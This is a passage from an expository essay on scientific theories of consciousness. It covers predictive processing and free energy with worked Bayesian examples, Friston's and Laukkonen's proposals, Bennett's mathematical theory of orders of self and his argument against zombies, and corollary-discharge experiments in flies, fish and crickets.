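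But the number of connections doesn't show how much influence each kind has. Physiologists usually describe the scarcer inputs from the sensory relay as the ones that drive cortical neurons. Timing is also a problem. Some areas respond differently to different categories of object within about a tenth of a second, and Barrett and Miller list this among the findings they still have to reconcile with their account. A prediction prepared in advance could explain this speed when the walker half expects a cat, but it is harder to see how it would explain an equally fast response to an unexpected picture.

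Good evidence shows that feedback affects even early processing. The evidence that categories start at the limbic edge is weaker, partly because many researchers stop recording before they reach it. Barrett herself told Quanta Magazine that any starting point is arbitrary, since signals constantly flow in both directions.

### The arithmetic of a prediction

A prediction and a signal rarely agree exactly, so the brain needs a way to combine them. The usual proposal is that it averages them, giving more weight to the more reliable one. Safron (2021) explains in *The Radically Embodied Conscious Cybernetic Bayesian Brain* that the measure of reliability is precision, the inverse of the variance, so a quantity that varies a lot has low precision.

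Take the woman lying in the dark again, and suppose that she is reaching for her own forearm. Her brain predicts that her fingers will land 10 cm above the wrist, with a variance of 1. The signal from her skin indicates 14 cm, but skin on the forearm is bad at locating touch, so the signal has a variance of 4. The precisions are 1 and 0.25, and the combined estimate is:

(1 × 10 + 0.25 × 14) ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 10.8 cm

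The error was 4 cm, and the estimate has moved a fifth of the way towards the signal. If the signal had been much sharper, with a precision of 4, the estimate would be 13.2 cm. Theorists of predictive processing often explain attention as raising a signal's precision, so that its errors change the brain's expectations more.

Deciding *whose* hand it is requires choosing between categories, and the standard tool for this is Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each possible cause by the probability that this cause would produce the evidence, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

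Say that before the touch arrives, the woman's brain gives a probability of 0.7 to the next touch being her own, because she has just moved her arm. The evidence is timing. If she caused the touch, there is a 0.9 probability that it will come when her movement predicts. If she didn't, the probability of such a match is only 0.1. When the timing does match:

P(self) = (0.7 × 0.9) ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.63 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 0.95

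Now suppose that the touch comes half a second late. The probability of a mismatch is 0.1 if the hand is hers and 0.9 if it isn't:

P(self) = (0.7 × 0.1) ÷ (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.07 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 0.21

The conclusion has reversed, and it is now almost four times as likely that somebody else is in the room. If her fingers are numb with cold, timing may be much less reliable, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.9 and 0.1. A mismatch then lowers the probability of self only to about 0.61, and she still takes the hand to be her own.

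This is easy with two possible causes, but real life has far too many to add up, so theorists suppose that the brain approximates Bayes' rule by reducing a quantity called variational free energy. In *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference*, Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024) show that this quantity can be split into two terms. Complexity measures how far a belief has moved from where it started, and the other term, which can be called inaccuracy, measures how badly the belief accounts for the signal. The table gives both terms, in natural logarithms, for three ways of responding to the late touch.

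| Belief that the touch is her own | Complexity | Inaccuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (no change) | 0 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 0.21 (Bayes' rule) | 0.52 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 0 (certain it is someone else) | 1.20 | 0.11 | 1.31 |

Ignoring the evidence raises free energy, and so does jumping to certainty. Free energy is lowest at the answer that Bayes' rule gives, so a brain that kept adjusting its belief to lower free energy would reach that answer without working through the rule.

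None of these calculations requires anyone to feel the touch. Kahl and Kopp (2018), in *A predictive processing model of perception and action for self-other distinction*, built a program that works similarly. It produces and detects handwriting movements, predicts the look and timing of each stroke, and uses the prediction errors to determine whether it made the movement. In simulations, it correctly identified its own actions. It has categories, predictions and a working self/non-self distinction, but it was meant as a model of movement control, not awareness.

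### The self as the likeliest cause

In the touch example, "self" is the name of one possible cause of a sensation. In *Am I Self-Conscious?* (2018), the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who developed the free-energy approach, argues that we can speak of a creature having a self only if its model of the world separates self from non-self. He suggests that self-consciousness may appear only when the creature has to work out who caused what it senses ("did I cause that or did you?").

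He also quotes the psychologists Matthew Apps and Manos Tsakiris, who apply the idea to recognising one's own body. On their view, the brain identifies its body as the one that is "the most likely to be 'me'", rather than by a fixed label. This would explain the rubber-hand illusion. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the strokes the participant sees and the strokes they feel always matched but had separate causes. Assuming that the touch happens where the participant sees it leaves less error to explain, even though it means accepting the rubber hand as part of the body. *Dynamical Relations in the Self-Pattern* points out that participants can correct the mistake by moving the hidden hand. This would be active inference, the framework's term for changing one's input to test a belief.

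Different predictions may produce different parts of the self. *Synthesizing the temporal self*, a review of robot models, connects the sense of agency with predicting the results of one's own movements, and the sense of owning a body with predicting signals from inside it. Recognising oneself in a mirror would depend on predicting sights that one's own movements cause. If so, one of these abilities could exist without the others, as the first section suggested.

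Anil Seth emphasises the inside of the body. *From hidden springs to endless oceans* (Sladky, 2026) quotes him describing the experiences of having a body and of being one as "Bayesian best guesses designed by evolution to keep us alive". When the brain predicts a body temperature of 37 degrees and the signals differ, it can give up the prediction or make the body shiver until the signals fit. A prediction the brain keeps in this way works as a target. Seth's self therefore resembles Edelman's, since both consist mainly of the body's regulated interior, whereas Friston's is closer to the agent that causes an action.

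This is a plausible account of how a brain could sort its input into "mine" and "not mine". In Woźniak's terms, though, it explains the "Me", the things that a person experiences as belonging to them, but not yet why there is an "I" having the experience. The brain can also attribute a sensation to the self without the person noticing. For example, most people don't know that their own touch feels weaker because they predicted it. *Minimal self-models and the free energy principle* (Limanowski and Blankenburg, 2013) addresses something closer to the "I" by applying the framework to minimal selfhood, the basic experience of being someone at all. But Kahl and Kopp's program has a simple self-model, so a theory that explains that experience by self-modelling still needs to specify which self-models come with experience.

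### Viruses and vegans

Friston accepts that prediction isn't enough, because he finds it nearly everywhere. A drop of ink in water disperses, while a living thing keeps returning to a small range of states, such as a certain body temperature or a coffee every morning. He argues that anything that does this behaves as if it were avoiding improbable states, which is mathematically the same as gathering evidence for a model of its surroundings. A virus does this, and so does natural selection, which in effect tests hypotheses about which bodies can survive in which places.

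Friston writes that a virus still lacks a model of what its own actions will lead to, which a vegan has. Consequences come after actions, so this model has to extend into the future, a property he calls "temporal thickness". It must also cover several futures, since the vegan can do only one thing at a time and has to choose. A virus responds only to what is happening now, and if it responds badly, selection replaces it with another virus. The vegan can compare the options internally and reject the bad ones before acting. Friston proposes that consciousness is inference about *my* future, and that it involves a self because the actions being compared are mine.

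The free energy in the table concerns a signal that has already arrived, but a creature that plans needs the free energy it can *expect* from each course of action. According to Whyte and colleagues, expected free energy depends on how far the likely outcomes are from those the creature prefers, how ambiguous the resulting signals will be, and how much the creature could learn. For example, the woman in the dark could switch on a lamp, which wouldn't change whose hand is on her arm but would make the next signal much easier to interpret.

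Friston supports the proposal by pointing to sleep, anaesthesia and coma, in which people lose the capacity for planned action and keep only reflexes. He also mentions studies in which researchers ask minimally conscious patients to imagine activities such as playing tennis. Imagining a game of tennis means simulating actions one isn't taking, so a patient who can do it has a thick model.

The evidence shows that planning and awareness often disappear together, but it can't show that awareness needs planning, because a patient who felt pain but couldn't imagine tennis on request would fail the test. Many experiences also seem to have little to do with choosing between futures. A toothache, for example, hurts even someone who is lying still and has given up trying to do anything about it. Friston could answer that such a person still has a thick model, even if they aren't using it to plan.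 But then awareness would depend on having the model, and he would need to say how thick it must be. The virus and the vegan are easy cases, but Edelman's lobster would be harder, and the proposal gives no threshold for deciding it.

The essay's glossary also defines consciousness more broadly than its main argument does. The glossary definition is approximate Bayesian inference, with no mention of the future, so even the virus would qualify as conscious. The main argument best explains how a creature can use information to choose what to do, which Block calls access consciousness.

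### A model that contains itself

In 2025 Friston, Ruben Laukkonen and Shamil Chandaria proposed the Beautiful Loop theory, which puts less weight on planning. Laukkonen explains the theory's three conditions in plain words in *Consciousness Catching Its Own Tail*, an interview with Asterisk magazine.

The first condition is a unified model of reality, which includes the surroundings, the body and the person's sense of being a subject. The second is that the brain's many possible interpretations of its input at any moment compete to enter this model. The winners are those with the highest precision that also fit the rest of the model. In the case of the touch in the dark, the timing might favour "my own hand", but that interpretation could still lose if the woman's current model has both her hands under the pillow.

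A model could meet both conditions and still run without anybody being aware of it, so there is a third condition. The finished model has to go back into the system as input, so that it contains information about itself. The theorists also add a "hyper-model", a layer that tracks how much precision the brain gives to predictions and errors at every level. Laukkonen connects this loop with the sense of knowing that one knows. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a framework for judging whether AI systems could be conscious, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) compare it to hearing one's own voice, or to the feedback when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. Two of the theory's three authors contributed to that paper.

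The microphone comparison makes the loop easy to picture, but it also shows that a loop alone is not enough for awareness. Sound circulates between the microphone and the loudspeaker, and nobody thinks the equipment is aware. The theory must therefore rely on what the loop carries, which is a whole model of reality and the precision assigned to its parts.

A second difficulty resembles the one that Searle raised against Damasio. If "knowing" means a felt sense of knowing, the theory assumes the experience it is meant to explain. If it means only that information about the model is available to the model, the theory still has to explain why this feels like anything. The loop might well explain how people reflect on their experiences and report them, but it is much less obvious that an animal has to know that it knows in order to be in pain.

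Laukkonen says that each condition can be tested, but admits that the loop is the hardest to test. His main evidence is that communication between brain regions breaks down when people lose consciousness under anaesthetics such as propofol, and when experienced meditators bring on a brief "cessation" of consciousness. A loop that spans the brain would need such communication, but so would the global neuronal workspace, which doesn't require a model to contain itself. The finding therefore supports theories based on widespread sharing of information without favouring Laukkonen's.

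The Beautiful Loop theory also gives the self a smaller part than Friston's earlier essay did. It places the model of oneself inside the model of reality, alongside the room and the hand, and proposes that awareness arises because the *whole* model feeds back into itself. If the theory is right, distinguishing self from non-self contributes to what people are aware of but isn't what makes them aware. Deane's *Consciousness in active inference* (2021) keeps the self at the centre by identifying awareness with a system's running estimate of how well its own actions are working, so it has to explain how awareness survives when the ordinary sense of self disappears.

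### If every process predicts, what makes some of them conscious?

The theories in this section share the weakness of being too broad. If the brain categorises at every stage, categorising can't by itself distinguish the conscious stages from the others, and the same is true of prediction. The brain predicts when it adjusts blood pressure and when it discounts the image's movement across the retina as the eyes move, and people are normally aware of neither. Adding the self doesn't solve this, because blood pressure is a state of one's own body and eye movements are one's own actions. Edelman's loop has the same problem. If bodily memory already influences the first stages of vision, contact between memory and perception is routine and can't by itself mark where awareness begins.

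Friston concedes the general point and notes that the principles of predictive coding can also simulate how single cells arrange themselves into a body. Chandaria and colleagues ask why some contents of the brain's model are conscious while others aren't. In their view, the answer decides whether predictive processing is a theory *of* consciousness or only a useful framework *for* studying it, a distinction that comes from Seth and the philosopher Jakob Hohwy.

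One reply is to look for a special kind of prediction, as in the proposals about thick models and loops. Whyte and colleagues, who include Friston, Seth and Hohwy, prefer a more cautious approach. They see it as an advantage that active inference isn't itself a theory of consciousness. They plan to model many well-studied effects, such as changes in what people see, and find out what the successful models have in common. They leave aside how consciousness evolved, so even if the plan works, it won't directly answer the question of origin.

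This approach has at least produced a definite experiment. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) tests the claim that what a person is conscious of can change only through active inference, which includes shifts of attention as well as movements. It uses motion-induced blindness, in which a moving pattern makes a stationary spot at the edge of vision seem to vanish. In the active condition, participants look towards where the spot was and press a button when it reappears. In the passive condition, they keep their eyes still while the computer shifts the whole display to copy the earlier eye movement, so that the retina receives the same images. If the claim is right, the spot should reappear sooner for participants who move their eyes. In a second version, the computer removes the spot as it nears the centre of vision, and only the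 active participants should see it.

The researchers were still collecting data when they published the plan in December 2025. They say that finding no difference would be strong evidence against the claim. Finding a difference would support it less strongly, because the two rival theories in the project also allow that moving one's eyes might help. The claim is hard to refute outright because Robinson and colleagues define active inference so broadly that it may be impossible to stop all of it without making the participant unconscious. The experiments can therefore only compare more active inference with less. They also can't show what else awareness requires, because every participant is awake and aware throughout. They test what makes one experience give way to another.

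Seth's emphasis on the body suggests instead that predictions matter for awareness when they help to keep a living thing alive. That would rule out Kahl and Kopp's program, which isn't alive, but few of an animal's predictions. In Barrett and Miller's account, every category helps to regulate the body, and even single-celled organisms can be said to categorise for this purpose. Someone who adopts their view of categories and Seth's view of the self must either accept that a bacterium may be aware or find a further difference between the bacterium and the walker.

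Barrett and Miller's theory is about how signals acquire meaning for an animal, and they don't try to explain why the animal is aware. They mention the creation of "lived experience" once, near the end, and add "whatever that means for the animal in question". If their theory is right, it explains how the walker's brain came to treat the furry animal as a cat to be stroked, but leaves open why she is aware of it.

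## Must an organism that learns what causes good and bad outcomes come to feel?

In *Why Is Anything Conscious?*, Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024) use a mathematical theory of learning to address why an animal is aware at all, a question Barrett and Miller leave open. In the March 2026 version, they argue that an organism under enough pressure to learn what helps and harms it will come to represent itself, and that an organism with such a self feels. The lead author, the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett, developed much of the mathematics in his doctoral thesis, *How to Build Conscious Machines* (2025).

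### Rules that leave the most options open

The theory starts from a world that can be in different states. Bennett and colleagues call any set of these states a "program", which is true whenever the world is in one of them. The program "it is raining" is the set of all states in which it rains. A body can take part in only a limited number of programs, which make up its vocabulary. The theory's other terms build on this vocabulary.

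| Term | In plain words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | The finite set of programs that makes up a body | v |
| Statement | Some of those programs, provided they can all be true at once | l ⊆ v, where the programs in l share at least one state |
| Extension | Every statement that contains the first one, including itself | E(l) = {y : l ⊆ y} |
| Policy | A statement that limits what the body does. It is correct if, given the inputs I, it leaves exactly the right outputs O | π, where E(I) ∩ E(π) = O |
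| Weakness | The number of statements in a policy's extension | w(π) = size of E(π) |
| Causal identity | A mark found in everything a particular agent brings about, and missing when that agent isn't the cause | c, contained in every intervention and in no observation |

Suppose a young badger has eaten several berries and done well on them. All were dark and soft and came from the bush beside its sett. Leaving out eating, suppose the badger has five programs: "dark", "soft", "from this bush", "across the stream" and "up the hill". A berry from this bush can't be across the stream or up the hill, but every other combination is possible.

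Two policies fit the badger's experience. "From this bush" has an extension of four statements, since it can stand alone or with "dark", "soft" or both. "Dark and soft" has five, since it can stand alone, with any one of the three places, or with "across the stream" and "up the hill" together. The second policy takes longer to state but is weaker, meaning it rules out less. Bennett recommends the weaker one, on the principle that "explanations should be no more specific than necessary."

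When he had software learn binary addition and multiplication from examples, it generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate when it preferred weak policies as when it preferred short ones. The proof that weak policies are the best bet assumes that the possibilities the learner hasn't met are all equally likely. If the dark, soft berries across the stream are poisonous, the badger would have been safer with the narrower policy.

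### Why forcing Alice into a raincoat won't bring rain

Bob has noticed that Alice wears a raincoat when it rains and at no other time. In his experience, the probability of rain given the raincoat is 1. Bob wants rain, so he points a gun at Alice and orders her to put the raincoat on.

Bob mistakenly uses one description for two different events. Alice sometimes puts on the coat because of the weather, but this time she puts it on because he threatened her. Her putting it on is evidence of rain only in the first case. If it rains on one day in five, the probability of rain after his threat is still 0.2.

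The computer scientist Judea Pearl deals with this by adding a "do" operator, which marks a value that somebody has set from outside. But Pearl's method needs someone to have already divided the world into variables such as "coat" and "rain". Bennett and colleagues want the learner to work out the divisions for itself. They write the observation as a statement, *obs*, and the intervention as a larger statement, *int*:

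*obs* = {Alice is wearing the coat}

*int* = {Alice is wearing the coat, Bob made her}

Subtracting *obs* from *int* leaves the part that marks Bob's involvement. On any one occasion this could include irrelevant details, such as the gun, so Bob has to compare many of his interventions and keep only what is present in all of them and absent when he just watches. The mark that remains, or the weakest one if several would do, is his causal identity for himself.

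Bob can apply the same method to other people. If another man, Larry, puts the coat on Alice, Bob needs a separate mark for Larry. Bob then has to work out who caused the event, as in Friston's account of self-consciousness.

Bennett (2026), in *No Selves, No Consciousness*, proves that an organism needs different internal states for a change it caused and an otherwise identical change it only observed, if it would do better by responding to them differently. If its internal state were the same in both cases, it would have to act the same way in both. The proof is convincing, but a single switch could supply the difference, and Kahl and Kopp's handwriting program already has something more elaborate.

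### Why only good and bad can be fixed

In this theory, a learner that builds its own categories starts with valence. Natural selection removes organisms that are drawn to what kills them, so the survivors are attracted to some states and repelled by others before they know what those states contain. They then form categories for whatever causes the good and bad outcomes. Bennett and colleagues call this the psychophysical principle of causality and formalise it as a theorem.

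The theorem concerns a learner that must include some fixed commitment in every policy, whatever the evidence. If survival doesn't require that commitment, and it rules out at least one survivable option that the policy would otherwise leave open, the policy is worse than it would be without the commitment. An optimal learner therefore can't keep anything fixed except the division between what it can survive and what it can't.

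The measure of cost is a simplified version of free energy:

cost in bits = log₂(number of survivable continuations) − log₂(number of those the policy keeps)

Suppose the badger could carry on in 16 ways that would keep it alive, and its policy allows 8 of them. The policy's complexity is log₂ 16 − log₂ 8 = 4 − 3 = 1 bit. If the badger is built so that every policy has to include "from this bush", and this leaves only 4 ways, the complexity rises to 4 − 2 = 2 bits. These figures cover only the complexity term of the free energy calculated earlier, not the inaccuracy term.

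The proof is short because forcing a commitment on a learner can remove options but not add any. The measure doesn't penalise fatal options, so a policy that allowed every possible action would incur no penalty. A separate requirement that the policy be correct has to exclude the fatal options.

The theorem is harder to apply to real animals because it allows only survival itself to stay fixed, and no animal can sense survival directly. Animals instead sense things like bitterness and pain, which are rough guides to survival. An inborn dislike of bitter food keeps an animal away from some poisons, but also from some nourishing plants. By the theorem's standard, the dislike is a commitment that an optimal learner would not make. Bennett and colleagues accept that inborn responses can be more efficient in a predictable environment. If so, the animals that actually evolved may have started with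 much more than bare valence.

### Three orders of self

An organism forms a causal identity only if its vocabulary is rich enough to express the category (the scale condition) and its fitness depends on having the category (the incentive condition). A bacterium that swims towards glucose has a fixed response to the chemical and meets neither condition, so in this theory it has no category for glucose, sweetness or hunger.

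The *first-order self* is the weakest mark that separates an organism's own interventions from matching events it only observes. Bennett and colleagues equate it with the ability to recognise reafference. They also prove that a learner that prefers weak policies will converge on this mark if every policy that keeps the organism alive includes it and the mark is itself such a policy. A self can therefore result from learning, provided that survival depends on the mark in this way.

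A *second-order self* is one organism's prediction of how another predicts it. Bennett and colleagues connect it to the philosopher Paul Grice's account of communication, in which a speaker means what they intend the listener to understand. To choose her words, Alice has to predict what Bob will think she intends. She can have many second-order selves, because Bob and Larry may see her differently.

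With a *third-order self*, Alice also predicts Bob's prediction of her prediction of his prediction of her. Bennett and colleagues associate this with having a life story and making commitments, because Alice can now treat what she does today as evidence to Bob of what she will do next year.

They use these orders to place organisms on a scale.

| Stage | What the organism has | Examples | Aware? |
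|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No responses that preserve it | Rock | No |
| 1 | Responses fixed by evolution | Single-celled protozoan | No |
| 2 | Learning | Nematode, box jellyfish | No |
| 3 | First-order self | Housefly | Yes |
| 4 | Second-order selves | Cat, dog, raven | Yes, with access consciousness |
| 5 | Third-order self | Human, possibly Australian magpie | Yes, with a life story |

This scale includes many more animals than Edelman's. It puts the boundary between nematodes and flies because a fly has to know whether it or the world has moved. A starving nematode searches more or less at random, while bees and ants can go back to food they found earlier. Box jellyfish can learn, but Bennett thinks their control is too scattered for one mark to accompany everything they do. He and his colleagues suggest that a first-order self may require a "solid" brain with lasting connections, unlike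 an ant colony, whose members keep moving around.

The evidence for the higher stages is uneven. A raven that knows another is watching may pretend to hide food in one place and later move it somewhere else, which suggests that it takes the other bird's view into account. Cats qualify partly because they hide from their prey, but a cat could learn that crouching behind things leads to more meals without considering what a mouse can see.

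### What the simulations tested

Bennett ran three simulations, one for each order of self. In the first, each randomly generated world had 32 to 64 states and a vocabulary of 9 to 13 programs. A one-program rule and a two-program rule fitted the training example equally well, like "from this bush" and "dark and soft". One learner chose the weakest correct rule, another the shortest, and a third one at random. Bennett then measured how much each choice reduced the odds that the rule would still hold when new constraints appeared.

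When all new constraints were equally likely, the weakest rule lost nothing, the shortest lost about 13 bits (odds roughly 8,000 times worse) and the random choice lost about 70 bits. The weakest rule's result was expected, because Bennett had proved that weak rules are optimal under that assumption. In the better test, the constraints had unequal probabilities. The weakest rule was still the best available 92 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the shortest.

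In the second simulation, a speaker had to send a symbol to a listener without knowing which code the listener used. A speaker that assumed the listener used the code from its training succeeded 18.5 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. A speaker that first sent two well-chosen test messages succeeded 92.6 per cent of the time, close to the 96.1 per cent for a speaker that knew the code. With randomly chosen test messages, the success rate was 84.5 per cent.

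The third was a game in which one player decides whether to trust another who could exploit them. Promises alone produced no trust. Accepting a loss to give up the option of exploiting the other player produced trust in 44 per cent of the worlds when the game was short, and in 95 per cent when the benefits of cooperation lasted five times as long. But players didn't need to bind themselves in this way when Bennett included some who always keep their word. Promises alone then produced trust 63 per cent of the time in the short game, more often than binding did.

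These reasonably demonstrate that the three abilities are useful, but they don't show that anything like a self has appeared. In the first simulation, "self" is just the name of the two-program rule, and the learners never act. In the simplest version of the communication problem, the second-order self is a record of whether the listener reverses the message, similar to the record a modem keeps when it tests a line before sending data. Bennett acknowledges that his theorems "are not sufficient conditions for phenomenology", meaning felt experience.

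### From a self to a feeling

The case for awareness therefore depends on the argument that connects the first-order self with feeling. This argument has five steps.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| An optimal learner keeps only valence fixed and builds its other categories from it | The first half is a theorem, given the definitions of "optimal" and "cost". The second is an interpretation of it |
| An organism that benefits from treating its own actions differently must mark them internally | Proved |
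| This mark is itself made of valence and accompanies everything the organism does | An interpretation of the mathematics |
| Whatever is made of valence has a quality | A philosophical premise |
| The quality of the mark is what it is like to be the organism | A philosophical premise |

The argument relies on the word "quality" to get from its third step to its fifth. Bennett and colleagues first call information processing qualitative because some states are good for the organism and others bad. They note that this isn't what other writers usually mean by experience. Later they use the word for the look of red and the smell of coffee. A thermostat's designer could label one temperature good and another bad without supposing that the thermostat felt either, so the argument needs to connect the two uses.

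A single cell is simply attracted or repelled. In a body with billions of cells, different parts are attracted and repelled at the same time, forming what Bennett and colleagues call a "tapestry" of valence, which differs from one situation to another. Hunger and thirst might be equally unpleasant overall, but they involve different parts of the body, so their patterns differ. Red can seem neutral because its pattern mixes attraction with repulsion. Bennett argues that qualia are nothing more than these patterns.

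This is a good explanation of why hunger and thirst *differ*, and it doesn't have to add value afterwards to a neutral picture of the world. But it has the same gap as Edelman's claim that qualia are discriminations, because much of this pushing and pulling in the body is unfelt. To explain why some of it is felt, Bennett would have to appeal to the first-order self, which he proposes is "what 'feels'" when the body is attracted or repelled. This is only a proposal, and he points out that this chapter of the thesis contains no mathematics, although it relies on the mathematics in earlier chapters.

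As a fallback, he points out that the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker, and later Andrew Barron and Colin Klein, had already linked subjective experience to reafference on biological grounds. This agreement between two lines of research gives some reason to take the mechanism seriously, but both still need a further argument to show that it produces feeling.

There is some uncertainty even about where feeling starts. Bennett and colleagues write that all living systems experience the world in a basic way, and that experience lies on a continuum. But in the same paper they describe a clear boundary at the first-order self and deny that there is anything it is like to be a nematode. In the thesis, Bennett places the start of phenomenal consciousness at the first-order self, but writes in discussing pain that "I must know that I feel to truly feel", and this knowledge requires a second-order self.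 On that view, a housefly with a damaged leg would be repelled by the damage without really being in pain.

### Are zombies impossible?

A philosophical zombie is a creature that acts exactly like a human but feels nothing. Bennett and colleagues argue that no such creature could exist:

1. Human access consciousness includes the ability to report what one is aware of.
2. Reporting in Grice's sense requires a second-order self, since the speaker has to predict how the listener will take the message.
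3. A second-order self is no use for this without a first-order self, because the speaker must also work out what their own actions will do.
4. An organism with a first-order self feels.
5. So nothing can have human access consciousness without feeling.

The second and third steps are plausible claims about what communication requires. The first uses a narrower idea of access than Block's. His definition includes information that guides action, so a fly that uses its self-mark to steer may well have access consciousness. Bennett and colleagues say that feeling without access is probably common partly because they tie access to communication.

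The fourth step, which concludes the previous argument, is the disputed one. By definition, a zombie would have the same valence, self-marks and predictions of other people as a conscious being. Someone who thinks zombies are possible can therefore accept every theorem in the paper and still imagine an organism that feels nothing. To rule this out, Bennett and colleagues need the premise that patterns of valence *are* qualia.

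They add that a human without qualia would process information less efficiently and so wouldn't be an exact copy. That also depends on the premise, because removing qualia changes the processing if qualia are the processing, but otherwise the copy could be just as efficient. They acknowledge this to some extent by making the conclusion conditional: *if* qualia are tapestries of valence, zombies are impossible. The paper's three axioms, which are supposed to hold in every conceivable world, don't include feeling. They are that there are things, that these differ or change, and that they extend in space.

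### Boundaries, consequences and timing

Chris Fields, Karl Friston and colleagues objected in 2025 that Bennett's theory didn't fit the free-energy principle or account for a boundary between a system and its surroundings. Bennett replies that the theory already includes this boundary, because it treats every body as a small world with its own vocabulary inside a larger one. The 2026 theorem also expresses the cost of a policy as a form of free energy. This is a fair answer to a technical objection, but a rock has this kind of boundary too, so the boundary doesn't help to explain awareness.

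*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) conflicts more directly with the theory. It argues that a system can distinguish events it causes from outside ones, and use the word "I" fluently, without having any experience. It says experience also requires "causal liability", meaning that the process itself must inherit the consequences of what it does. Bennett and colleagues could answer that their organisms meet this requirement, because valence comes from the risk of dying. But a nematode also learns from outcomes and can die of its mistakes. If bearing the consequences is what matters, it isn't obvious why the nematode should feel nothing while the fly feels something.

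The problem is clearer in a machine. Suppose an engineer combined Darwin III's inherited values with Kahl and Kopp's method of recognising self-produced movements, so that the machine learned to mark its own actions because doing so led to better outcomes. The machine would seem to have a first-order self, and the theory would then imply that it feels.

Bennett may be able to exclude it on grounds of timing. *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time* (Bennett, 2026) contrasts "Chord", in which the parts of a conscious state have to occur together, with "Arpeggio", in which they can follow one another within a short window. If Chord is right, a computer that carries out one step at a time can't have any experience that needs two simultaneous contributions. In the thesis, Bennett saw no conclusive way to decide between Chord and Arpeggio.

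Accepting Chord would create a problem, though, because a machine could then go through all the steps that a human brain does, one after another, and behave just like a person without feeling anything. Bennett could reply that the machine would adapt less efficiently than a person and so wouldn't be a true copy. But he would need to show this, since a fast enough machine might take the steps in turn and still adapt as efficiently.

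## Did awareness begin when animals could tell their own movements from events in the world?

Bennett's first-order self requires an animal to recognise the changes it causes in its own senses. Biologists have studied this ability in living animals since 1950, and some of them also think awareness began with it. Their proposals start from nerve circuits instead of theorems, so they are easier to check, because experimenters can find out which animals have the circuits.

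### How a fly allows for its own turning

A worm pulls back when something touches its skin, but not when its own crawling rubs its skin against the ground. Vallortigara (2021), in *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness*, quotes this example from Bjorn Merker. The receptors in the worm's skin can't distinguish the two kinds of contact, because they respond to pressure whatever the cause. Fukutomi and Carlson (2020), in *A History of Corollary Discharge*, explain that the central nervous system makes the distinction, using signals called corollary discharges, which are derived from its own commands to the muscles.

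The German researchers Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt found evidence for this by turning a fly's head upside down. If the surroundings move to the right, a fly turns right to follow them, which keeps its view steady. But when the fly turns left of its own accord, the surroundings also move to the right across its eyes. The reflex should turn it back to the right, yet it completes the left turn.

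The fly might switch the reflex off whenever it moves, or it might predict how far the view will slide and subtract that from what its eyes register. To find out which, von Holst and Mittelstaedt rotated the fly's head by 180 degrees about the body's long axis and held it there with wax, so that leftward and rightward movement were swapped in the fly's vision. The table uses invented figures to show what subtraction would then do when the fly turns left.

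| | Normal head | Rotated head |
|---|---|---|
| Movement that the eyes register | 10 to the right | 10 to the left |
| Movement that the fly predicts | 10 to the right | 10 to the right |
| What is left after subtracting | 0 | 20 to the left |
| What the reflex does | Nothing | Turns the fly further left |

The fly with the rotated head circled continuously in whichever direction it had started, but it moved normally in the dark. Subtraction explains both this circling and why a fly with a normal head can turn freely. If the fly had switched off the reflex, the position of its head wouldn't have mattered. If it had made no correction at all, it would still have circled, but a fly with a normal head couldn't have turned freely.

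In the same year, the American neuropsychologist Roger Sperry rotated one eye of a swellfish and covered the other. The fish circled too. It stopped circling when he removed the part of the midbrain that received signals from the rotated eye, but not when he removed other regions. Sperry coined the term "corollary discharge". Fukutomi and Carlson use von Holst and Mittelstaedt's term, "efference copy", more narrowly, only for signals that subtract the expected input.

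These experiments showed that something was correcting for movement, but they didn't record the signal. Later researchers had to rule out feedback from the moving body as well. In crayfish, for example, some visual neurons stop responding when the animal moves its eye, but they also stop when an experimenter moves it. No command has gone to the muscles in the second case, so feedback must be responsible. Researchers usually solve this by preventing the movement and testing whether the command alone still changes the animal's sensory responses.

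A male cricket sings by rubbing his wings together. Poulet and Hedwig report in *A corollary discharge mechanism modulates central auditory processing in singing crickets* that the song reaches 100 decibels, loud enough to interfere with his own hearing. In *The cellular basis of a corollary discharge* (2006), they traced the protection of his hearing to a single type of neuron. Each time he makes a pulse of sound, this neuron inhibits the cells that carry signals from his ears. According to the University of Cambridge's *Corollary discharge mechanism during singing*, the neuron runs the length of the nervous system, and the circuit that produces the song's rhythm also drives it.

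A singing cricket's wings also stir the air, which could set off his escape reflex, but a separate pathway prevents this. He therefore has at least two ways of discounting the effects of his own singing, and neither requires a general category of "things I did".

Animals sometimes use the sensory signals they cause instead of discarding them. African mormyrid fish sense nearby objects with their own electric pulses, but these pulses interfere when a fish is listening for another fish's. Corollary discharge suppresses the response to the fish's own pulses in one pathway and enhances it in another.

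### Awareness as a stable world to act in

People see a room that stays still even though their eyes and heads move. They don't experience the corrections that keep it still, or the thousands of muscle movements involved in crossing it. Merker (2005), in *The liabilities of mobility*, uses this contrast to work out what awareness is for. He suggests that it arose in mobile animals with centralised brains because it made decisions easier. An animal choosing between food and a hiding place needs to know where each is, and it can choose more easily if its brain has already removed the effects of its own movement from what it senses.

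On this view, distinguishing one's own movement from outside change is an unconscious process that helps produce awareness. This explains well why people experience a world of objects rather than a stream of corrections for their own movement, but it doesn't show that the result has to be felt. A camera with image stabilisation also removes the effects of its own movement, and nobody thinks it sees the steady picture.

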